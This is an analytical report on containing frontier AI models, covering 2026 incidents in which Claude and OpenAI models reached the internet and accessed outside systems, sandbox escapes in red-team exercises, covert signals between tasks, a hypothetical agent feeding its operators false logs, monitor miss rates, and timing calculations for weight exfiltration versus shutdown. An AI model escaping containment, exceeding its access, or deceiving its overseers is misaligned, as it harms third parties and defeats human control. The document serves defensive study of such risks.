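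Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January, and Anthropic did not find that set until August. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

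People relied on a barrier that was not working, as they did with the leaking drains at Pirbright. A technician should be able to catch this kind of fault easily before a test begins by trying to reach an outside address from inside the system. The SL5 draft builds on general US government security rules that require operators to test regularly whether data can get out.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Disconnecting such a model limits the damage it can do during a test, but it may behave the same way once reconnected.

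OpenAI's first major failure also came in July. Its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI spent two weeks without running reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer.

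OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described new controls designed so that breaking into one program would not be enough to reach the internet. If the monitoring system found a likely breach of a critical boundary, it would alert several teams, who were expected to pause the activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation it covered, and wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

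About a month later, on 20 September, a model in training reached the internet through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, they were about two hours late.

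The detection was fast by most standards, but it would have been barely fast enough to prevent a theft over a good connection. OpenAI reported questions to a chatbot, not a transfer of weights. If the model had been sending weights at 10 gigabits per second, about 90 per cent of a terabyte would have left before the alert, and 12 terabytes could have left by the time staff stopped the run. A limit of 1 megabit per second would have hardly slowed the questions, but even with the failed shutdown it would have held the transfer to about 1.2 gigabytes, or roughly a tenth of one per cent of the weights.

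OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and abandoned the model involved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. The company resumed its top training work after 11 days, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

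### Moving tests and training offline

In October both companies restricted their models' access to the live internet. On the 9th, Anthropic suspended it for all internal evaluations. The same day, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form it should not have, which would not have reached the real site if Claude had been using an offline copy. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents.

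On 23 October OpenAI announced that its frontier training would use a stored copy of the web until better safeguards were available. One reason OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives for treating training more strictly than public use is that a model in development may not yet have completed its safety training.

OpenAI also had teams of its strongest models attack the new defences. According to Constantin's report, the models processed hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Some escaped from the virtual machines meant to confine them, and others passed signals between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI sent fixes to the affected public software projects and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It found no easy escape route that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws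 it does not know about.

The exercise was evidently a serious test, since it found real flaws in widely used software. It also shows that a virtual machine is secure only until someone finds the next bug, whereas a computer with no outside connection does not need bug-free software to stay off the internet. OpenAI has so far accepted some of the software risk so that it can run and watch its tests.

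The public record probably understates how often models get online by accident, because most of it comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic's first search of its own files missed a case. The record is better evidence of causes than of frequency. The unauthorised actions followed from an open setting, a configuration error or a flaw in the controls, and the same fault would have caused the same problem in a remote data centre.

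The new restrictions apply to training and testing. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed containment as the safeguard for the research stage, but relied mainly on alignment tests, monitoring, and blocking of misuse for models that staff or customers use. Customers want models that can work online, so an operator who isolates a model during training will usually reconnect it later.

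### Whether a useful AI can be kept harmless

Long before these incidents, several writers argued that disconnecting an AI could never be enough to contain it, because a useful AI has to give people answers. If the AI is much more capable than they are, they may act on an answer without foreseeing the consequences.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made this case in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He asked readers to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, one minute for the captors is nearly two years for the prisoners. He thought the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice, over years of their own time, that also happened to set them free.

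Vinge's prisoners benefit from the time their captors spend thinking. An operator can remove much of this advantage by pausing the computer between answers. But a pause does not make the readers any better at understanding the answer, so it helps less if the system is far more capable as well as faster.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter form of confinement, in which the AI would live in a simulated world and no information would pass between that world and ours. He concluded that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless, because people would need to observe it, and observing it lets information out. He also saw value in limiting the information that goes in, since a system that knows little about people will find it harder to manipulate them.

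Developers gave up that second protection when they began training models on enormous amounts of human writing. Using an offline copy of the web prevents a model from acting on live sites, but the copy still contains much about how people think and what persuades them. The SL5 draft does not restore the protection, because its screening is meant to detect attacks hidden in the data, not to remove knowledge of human psychology.

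*Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) suggests that an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an AI that acts freely but could still be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, 2016) examines containers for testing an advanced AI before deployment. It warns that even a test gives the system a chance to tamper with its surroundings, copy itself to the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous.

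Containment for testing is easier to defend than permanent confinement, because a tester may need only a score or a record of what the system tried to do, while a customer wants large amounts of advice, software and designs.

Supporters of isolation can reply that the operator decides what form an answer takes. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million messages (2^20), far too few for the system to compose a persuasive speech or a working program. A 500-word memo gives it vastly more freedom. But even a yes-or-no answer can be dangerous if it is wrong, since a false "yes" when asked whether a drug is safe could kill many people.

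Someone therefore has to check the answers as well, and this works best when checking is much easier than finding the answer. A computer program can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, and clever wording cannot get a false step past it. Chemists can test a proposed material in a laboratory. Software is harder to check because a test may miss a hidden function that nobody thought to look for, and long-term political advice has no comparable test. The safe uses are few compared with what companies now sell, though Turchin's view that a very effectively isolated AI could do little beyond abstract mathematics seems slightly too pessimistic.

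Thiergart and colleagues suggest another way to narrow the output. The strongest model stays in its enclave and sends out only a general plan for an experiment, which a less capable model then carries out. This keeps the more dangerous system away from most of the tools. But the weaker model may not recognise a harmful step, so a person or a separate test still has to check the plan.

The older argument refutes the claim that disconnection makes an AI harmless, but it does not establish that narrow, checked answers are as risky as a live connection. In the 2026 incidents, models acted directly on other people's systems, which a model that could return only a test score could not have done.

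People can check much less text than a bandwidth limit would let through. A reviewer who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours gets through 96,000 words a day. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry 1.8 billion words a day, enough for nearly 19,000 reviewers. If a site has ten reviewers and releases only what they have read, its average output is about 530 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take more than 400 years to leave the site. The reviewers would still have to read what the model wrote, so a model that could persuade one of them to approve something harmful would not need to get past the network controls.

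## Controlling the people who can enter

People have to carry data and parts into an air-gapped site and carry results out, so a spy who cannot reach the computers from abroad will look for one of these people instead. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a news report that the Stuxnet operation set up several front companies to get one mechanic with a flash drive into Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz.

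A recruiter can also lie about who they are. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service might pose as a campaigner with a plan to slow AI down and approach an engineer who believes it is advancing too fast, and the engineer might never find out. Other recruiters pay people, threaten their families, or blackmail them by asking for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threatening to report it. A government can train suitable candidates for years before they apply for a job. RAND adds that much of the risk comes from honest mistakes by staff.

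The AI may try to persuade staff too. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) goes further and treats a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, as an insider itself. A model used in a government agency has authorised access, as an employee does, and could do the same kinds of damage. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) suggests that security practitioners and AI experts work on this risk together. Some methods for managing employees are easy to apply to a model, such as limiting what each worker can access, but background checks are a poor fit because a newly trained model has no work history.

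### Fewer people with access

If each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of becoming a harmful insider, the chance of having at least one in a given year is about 39 per cent with 500 people and about 3 per cent with 30. The one in 1,000 figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate for AI companies, but a smaller group lowers the chance whatever the rate is.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how far to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A partial solution is to let most researchers use the weights only through software that runs their experiments but does not let them copy the file.

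The count also has to include people without a login. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners once installed keystroke recorders at a London branch of the Sumitomo Mitsui bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. If a site has 30 trusted researchers and 200 cleaners, guards and electricians, its operator has to count all 230 as potential risks, unless the 200 are kept away from the machines.

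### Vetting and continued monitoring

The best-developed model for vetting is the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who guard, maintain or could launch nuclear weapons. An official reviews each person's security and medical records and interviews them before they start. Afterwards, staff must report changes in their own lives, such as new medication or serious debts, and worrying behaviour in colleagues. A commander can take someone off nuclear duties without proof of wrongdoing, because the only test is whether the person is reliable.

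The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies a similar approach to AI companies. It divides jobs into five sensitivity levels, each adding requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Main requirements added |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A detailed form about the person's background, a confidentiality agreement, and periodic checks of criminal records and computer accounts |
| 3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
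| 4 | Interviews with the person and their references, and notice of travel |
| 5 | Intensive monitoring on the most sensitive systems, and restrictions after the person leaves |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Between screenings, it watches for warning signs, including disputes with colleagues, which often come before sabotage or theft.

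Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company cannot buy government clearances for its staff, because a US agency has to sponsor the applicant and the job has to require access to classified information, according to RAND. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens, and whether a company could carry out the monitoring in California and Illinois, where privacy law is strict. These gaps are large because many AI researchers are foreign citizens and several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

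The draft's entry rule creates another difficulty. Anyone below the highest clearance level must be escorted in the protected rooms at all times by someone at that level. Those rooms include every office where researchers use the network. If one escort can watch five people, a developer with 200 researchers needs 40 escorts, or else it must clear most of the researchers to the top level. Either choice enlarges the top-level group, which the experts wanted to keep small.

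### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

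If the FBI was right, nearly every control failed. Ivins had permission to handle the spores, and he spent many evenings alone in the laboratory in the weeks before the letters went out. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that he had a long history of mental illness, for which he would have lost his clearance had the army known about it. Checking the stock would not have helped much, because a scientist can take a tiny sample of bacteria and grow more elsewhere, leaving the original looking untouched.

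American rules became stricter after the attacks. A 2002 law made the FBI check everyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens against criminal and other records. Later rules added suitability assessments and continued monitoring for people with access to a shorter list of pathogens that includes anthrax. The 2002 check alone would probably not have caught Ivins, who had no criminal record, so the later additions matter more.

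### The engineer at Google

Google took about a year and a half to catch Linwei Ding, a software engineer who was copying its confidential files. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company.

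Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided detection by pasting text into a note-taking program and converting the notes to PDF files, and that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. The SL5 rules on foreign contacts and second jobs apply to cases like this, but they depend on staff reporting honestly. Screening every 13 months might not have caught him in time either, since the main uploads took only about 12 months. The draft's entrances, which admit one person at a time and require more than a badge, would have made it harder for the colleague to scan in for him.

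In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing.

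The judge described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still worked for many months, and a trained spy would presumably have done better. The documents Ding took were about AI chips and supercomputing, and were small enough to pass through almost any bandwidth limit.

### Two people for every sensitive task

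Under the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, anyone near a weapon must be with a second person, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people in the protected rooms at all times. They also require two approvals for operations on the weights, at least one from someone at the highest level. A company can enforce the two approvals by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's half works alone.

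If one employee in 100 is hostile and the company pairs people at random, both members of a pair will be hostile only about one time in 10,000. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two conspirators to arrange to work together. Pairing still depends on the honest partner paying attention. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles on a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing.

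The rule also gives less protection against a persuasive AI, because two people who read the same misleading explanation may both believe it. A second copy of the model would be an even weaker check on the first, since the copies share flaws. It would help if the second approver saw only the request and the underlying evidence, not the model's argument for it.

### Searches, storage devices and Edward Snowden

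Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied classified documents at its site in Hawaii and gave them to journalists in 2013. According to MPR News' *NSA* (2014), the agency told Congress that a civilian co-worker had let Snowden use a digital key to reach a network that had been closed to him, and that Snowden captured the co-worker's password as it was typed in. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

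Snowden reportedly used other people's logins to get secret data, which may have been easier because all of the staff involved worked in a vetted environment. WNYC's *Snowden Reportedly Used Others' Login Info To Get Secret Data* suggests that people drop their guard when they believe somebody has already checked their colleagues. Vetting can therefore weaken the two-person rule, which depends on each person staying slightly suspicious of the other.

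Searches can catch trusted staff who smuggle storage devices, but a one-terabyte memory card is smaller than a fingernail, so a guard looking through bags could easily miss it. RAND's requirements for its highest security level include supervised access for everyone and regular, rigorous inspection of devices. Disabling the computers' ports is probably more reliable than searching pockets, because a hidden card is then useless. Someone still has to be able to move data for legitimate work, and the site needs to know exactly who has that ability.

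When Snowden left, the NSA had no reliable list of the people with privileged access or of those allowed to use removable storage, according to Motherboard. In a 2016 report, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had introduced two-person access to its data centres but had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of staff authorised to transfer data (Government Executive, 2017). Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general found that plans for two-person access had still not been carried out in some places and that staff were not scanning removable storage for viruses, according to an article on the Interesting People mailing list. An AI company with less experience of secrecy could easily take as long to put such controls in place.

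A site also needs to check the devices people bring in. In 2008 a program called Agent.btz infected US Defense Department computers from a flash drive that someone had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. A site can give each incoming drive to a separate team, which copies the approved files to a clean drive and keeps the original outside.

### Separate duties

Edward Snowden was a systems administrator. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that Snowden's job included working across many databases and that he was skilled at avoiding detection. Separating duties makes it harder for an insider to misuse such access unnoticed. The person who writes code for handling the weights does not also approve it, and administrators cannot edit the log of their own actions.

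Companies can divide knowledge as well as tasks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* makes this the central principle for protecting research methods, since a company can lock up a file of weights but cannot search an engineer's memory. If each team knows only its own part of a new training method, a thief who recruits one engineer gets only that part. However, people who see only their part may miss a danger that would be obvious from the whole. The company therefore needs a few safety reviewers who can see all of the research, which makes them attractive targets.

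### Suppliers and contractors

An escort can watch a mechanic work but may not know whether the mechanic's parts are genuine. Thiergart and colleagues therefore extend the controls to suppliers. An AI developer keeps a list of every direct supplier, ranks them by how much damage each could do, and passes its security requirements down to the suppliers' subcontractors. Outside hardware developers receive sensitivity levels like those of employees. Inspectors check important components for signs of tampering, for example with X-rays.

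Under the draft, developers would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. If a saboteur has altered 300 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With only ten altered chips, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The test also has to recognise the alteration. Sampling works well against careless counterfeiters but less well against a government that needs only a few compromised chips, so the draft also calls for chips that protect themselves against a compromised host computer.

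Contractors can also create risk without touching any hardware. *Closing the AI Security Gap* discusses a reported case from April 2026 in which outsiders reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Someone with a working account can use a model without stealing its weights, so the people who manage contractors' accounts need as much scrutiny as those who guard the building.

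### What remoteness does to the staff

A remote site makes arrivals and departures much easier to control. If everyone comes by one boat or one road, guards can record each journey and question anyone who turns up unexpectedly. In the FBI's account, Ivins drove several hours to New Jersey to post the anthrax letters, and nobody noticed he had gone. On an island with a staff ferry, the trip would at least have left a record.

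Snowden's case, by contrast, suggests that distance from headquarters can weaken security. The NSA had not installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site because there was too little bandwidth to install it and make sure it worked, according to Reuters' *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site*. Clapper acknowledged that security there was weaker than at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. The site was near Honolulu, so it was not isolated from people. A truly isolated site would have the same trouble getting upgrades and specialists, and probably more.

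Remote siting also makes recruitment harder. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC's security needs would conflict with hiring openly from around the world, and making researchers live somewhere remote would shrink the pool of candidates further. A developer might respond by relaxing its standards or by letting its best people log in from a city, which would undo the isolation. It could also rotate crews, as oil companies do on offshore platforms, but if staff work one month in two, 30 jobs require 60 people, all of whom have access.

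Isolation is also hard on staff. People who spend the winter at Antarctic stations often report poor sleep, irritability and low mood. In 2018 an engineer at Russia's Bellingshausen station stabbed a colleague. In a 2022 report for the US National Science Foundation, 59 per cent of women surveyed about the American Antarctic programme said they had experienced harassment or assault there. Participation was voluntary, so the true rate may differ. Someone harassed or assaulted at a remote station depends on their employer for food, housing and the flight home, which makes it hard to complain and could expose them to blackmail.

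Close-knit groups may also protect their members. In January 2014 the US Air Force suspended about 90 nuclear launch officers at Malmstrom, a base in rural Montana, for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about the cheating and not reporting it. They were roughly half of the base's launch officers, and all had passed the reliability programme. The Air Force blamed pressure to get perfect scores more than the location, so the case is weak evidence about remoteness but stronger evidence that vetted people do not always report each other, even though they are supposed to under the programme.

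Scientists in the Soviet Union's secret closed cities lived behind fences and needed permits to leave, but they had comfortable housing and well-stocked shops. This arrangement depended on continued state funding. In 1996 the director of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, in the Urals, killed himself after the government had left his staff unpaid for months. Unpaid scientists in a town with one employer are easier to bribe, so a remote AI site would need reliable funding for as long as it held dangerous models.

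Secrecy also protected managers from outside scrutiny. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works, beside another closed city in the Urals. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of contaminated villages, but did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989. At an isolated AI site, a few managers might control the model, the guards and the only transport out. They could misuse the model themselves, and an employee who objected might have no safe way to tell anyone.

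Outside inspectors can reduce this danger. The NRC stations at least two inspectors at every American nuclear power plant and limits how long they stay, so they do not become too close to the staff. Inspectors at a remote AI site would also need a way to contact their own agency, and to leave, without the director's permission.

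## Building a facility that can be shut down or destroyed

If the controls on a site's network and staff fail, somebody has to stop the model before it escapes. The developer can stop the program, the site's staff can unplug the network or cut the power, and a government can try to force a shutdown from outside. As a last resort, someone can destroy the machines. Harsher methods can work when milder ones have failed, but they do more damage, and outsiders usually need longer to arrange them.

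Colgan and colleagues, in their Brown University white paper, put the options short of physical destruction on a ladder of six steps.

| Step | Who acts | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The developer, or the company running the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Voluntary disconnection from the network, and cancelling the system's passwords and accounts | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
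| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| Shutting down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control of its own systems |
| Forced disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the owner of the building | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
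| Disconnection from the electricity grid | The power company, grid operator or government | The site has backup power, or the system moves to computers abroad |

Cutting grid power is relevant only when milder steps have failed. Those steps may fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, an intruder controls its systems, or officials do not agree in time that the situation is serious enough. A capable AI could cause all of these failures at once, for example by deceiving managers and sending them false monitoring data.

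Colgan and colleagues describe a case in which cutting the power might be useful. A medium-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) in rented data centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and extracts payments that it labels consulting fees. It also gives the firm false logs, so nothing looks wrong. The original developer cannot control this copy or turn it off. Colgan and colleagues keep the example moderate because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe.

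### Stopping the program and unplugging the cables

A developer can stop a program within seconds if the command works. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product sold by Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, one agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the passwords and permissions the agent needs. It would not help against an agent that has obtained other passwords or is already running elsewhere. Ordinary faults can also interfere with a shutdown, as in September, when OpenAI's automatic stop failed and staff had to end a run by hand.

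Someone also has to notice a problem before deciding to shut the facility down. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks and repeated the test ten times. The monitors caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time.

Disconnecting the cables is more dependable because it works even if the model's software does not respond to commands. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial". Staff can do it in a minute or so if they know where every cable runs and the building has no wireless link. The machines can stay on, so investigators can still examine what the model was doing.

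Cutting a facility's network lines from outside is harder. A commercial data centre may have lines from many carriers, and a government would have to reach all of them. A purpose-built site could have a single outside line that ends at a known point, which would be much easier to cut. This design would not stop a model from deceiving the people inside.

Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that the signal could work the other way round, with each chip running only while it received a message from the authorities, perhaps once a minute. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related design in which chips would need a valid licence to operate. With either design, the model stops if contact is lost, so nobody has to get a shutdown command through to it. But an enemy who jammed the signal could stop every site that relied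 on it, and the office sending the signal would become an obvious target for spies.

### Cutting the power

The operator can open the site's own circuit breakers within minutes, cutting off both the grid supply and the generators. A power company can cut off only the grid supply, and US law makes that slow. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently stop an AI this way both quickly and legally. If the company refused to cooperate, the government would realistically need a court order.

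Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that lawmakers did not write US electricity law with a facility in mind whose computers could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away. A rogue AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere by the time a court acted. Officials have some emergency powers over data centres' electricity, but have used them for a different purpose. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary authorised grid operators to tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, Fortune (2026) reported. This left more grid power for other customers while the data centres kept running.

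Backup power is the main technical obstacle to shutting down a facility, as in the two cases that Colgan and colleagues cite. In Northern Virginia alone, data centres have switched to backup power during grid disturbances several times. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure there put a high-voltage line out of service, and data centres responded by switching about 3,800 megawatts of demand to their own supplies, according to PJM, the grid operator. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

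Generators can also run for a long time. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environmental regulator as saying that data centres ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in summer 2025. To shut such a site down, a government would have to stop fuel deliveries as well as cut grid power.

Sudden disconnection also strains the grid. After the disconnection in July 2026, power stations were producing more than customers were using, so voltage and frequency rose sharply. PJM, the grid operator, needed nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within its limits. It avoided significant reliability problems, but a government that planned to cut off many large sites at once would need to prepare the grid operator first.

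Some new sites may have little grid power to cut. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports plans to give 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts, their own power supplies. If a remote site runs entirely on its own gas turbines, outsiders can cut off the gas but have no electricity line to disconnect.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a model after a serious incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according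 to Hall.

The bill would shorten the legal process when a developer can obey but is unwilling to. If the developer has lost control of the model, a fine cannot restore that control, and the bill contains no procedure for cutting a building's electricity. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and too little on how to stop it.

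The bill is also poorly suited to isolated sites. It covers companies that make a model available to others, so it apparently would not apply to a model that a laboratory used only for its own research. A developer that received a shutdown order would also have to preserve the weights, which investigators would need, so the dangerous model would still exist.

The government could license construction of a new remote site only if the owner agreed to an emergency procedure and the design included a single control to shut off the grid supply, the generators and the fuel together. Officials would then not need to seek the owner's consent or work out which switch to use during an emergency.

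### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer system and building with these controls built in. Guillotine is a hypervisor, a system that supervises what other software on a computer can do. Ordinary hypervisors often share processors with the programs they supervise, so a program can sometimes learn about the hypervisor from traces left in the shared hardware. In Guillotine, the model and the hypervisor run on separate processors with separate memory.

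The supervising processors can freeze the model's processors, read and change their memory, or turn them off. No wiring runs in the other direction, so the model cannot read or change the supervisor's memory. To use a disk or a network, the model leaves a request in a shared area, and the supervisor decides whether to carry it out. The design needs special chips, and Mickens and colleagues present it as a direction for research.

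Guillotine has six levels of isolation.

1. Standard. The model can receive and send data under normal supervision.
2. Probation. The supervisor restricts what goes in or out, or keeps more detailed records.
3. Severed. The model loses every outside connection, but its processors stay on so that people can examine them.
4. Offline. All processors lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. Staff can reconnect them later.
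5. Decapitation. The system damages the cables, so staff have to replace them before anyone can restart the model.
6. Immolation. Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or some other physical means destroys the computers, the cables and the cooling equipment.

Seven administrators control the level. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes five. An AI would have to win over at least five of them to prevent a shutdown, since any three who held out could order it. If each administrator independently had a 10 per cent chance of giving in, five or more would do so about once in 5,700 cases. The chance would be higher if the same argument persuaded several of them.

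The voting rule makes unnecessary destruction more likely. Mickens and colleagues do not require more votes for immolation than for unplugging the cables, so three administrators who panicked or took bribes could burn down a facility worth billions of dollars. On the same 10 per cent assumption, at least three of the seven would give in about once in 39 cases. A cautious owner might require three votes to unplug the cables and five to start a fire.

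The control room and the supervising processors exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them, so cutting the control room's connection does not disable the safeguards. Mickens and colleagues also want inspectors to check the kill switches in person, as inspectors do under nuclear arms treaties. Safeguards can fail when maintenance is postponed, as at Pirbright, where pipes leaked after years of delayed repairs. Inspectors can test a cable cutter fairly often, but they can never fully test a system meant to destroy the building without destroying it.

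Fire may also be unnecessary for getting rid of the weights. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Disks keep theirs, but if the weights on them are encrypted, deleting the key makes them unreadable within seconds, as long as nobody has kept another copy of it. This costs almost nothing compared with destroying the hardware, but physical destruction does more to prevent someone from training or running another model on the same machines.

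Guillotine is meant for finished models in use. A developer worried about escape during training would have to adapt it to a much larger system, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

### Acting before a usable copy exists

Destroying a facility contains the model only if

T(detect) + T(decide) + T(act) < T(copy)

where T(copy) is the time from the start of an escape until a usable copy exists somewhere else. The other three terms are the times people need to notice the escape, decide what to do and do it. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

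Suppose a model starts sending its weights out of a site under the following conditions.

- The weights fill one terabyte, and the outside line carries 1 gigabit per second, so a full copy takes 2 hours and 13 minutes.
- An alert goes off after 12 minutes, as it did in OpenAI's September incident.
- Staff use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for ruling out a false alarm, and then need one minute to unplug the line.
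- If staff do not act, a court needs three days to order a grid cut, and the generators have fuel for two more days.

The last column of the table gives the amount that has left if nobody has yet interrupted the transfer.

| Time since the escape began | Event | Amount sent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | The alert goes off | 9 per cent of the weights |
| 42 minutes | Staff decide that the alarm is real | 32 per cent |
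| 43 minutes | Staff unplug the line | 32 per cent |
| 2 hours 13 minutes | The copy is complete | 100 per cent |
| 3 days | The court orders the grid cut | 32 full copies |
| 5 days | The generators run out of fuel | 54 full copies |

The staff act 90 minutes before the transfer finishes, while the court acts nearly three days after it finishes. A thief with only a third of the weights does not have a working model, but might return for the rest.

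The margin disappears if the model first compresses its weights to a quarter of their size, because the copy is then complete after 33 minutes, ten minutes before anyone unplugs the line. Slow detection would be worse still. In July, OpenAI's models operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article by supporters of the bill. No switch could have made up for that delay, but OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, according to Axios.

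The forum post *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that faster shutdown mechanisms may be only "a minor palliative" against systems that gain power very quickly. Slowing the facility's external data connection does more than speeding up shutdown. At 1 megabit per second, only about 5 per cent of the weights could be copied out before a shutdown, even by the five-day legal route.

The decision to shut down may be the hardest part to speed up. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, because stopping a system disrupts their work and sets them back against competitors. Staff who have seen several false alarms will also hesitate to cause another expensive stoppage. One solution is to let the duty engineer unplug the outside line on weak evidence, since plugging it back in is easy, and require stronger evidence before anyone destroys equipment.

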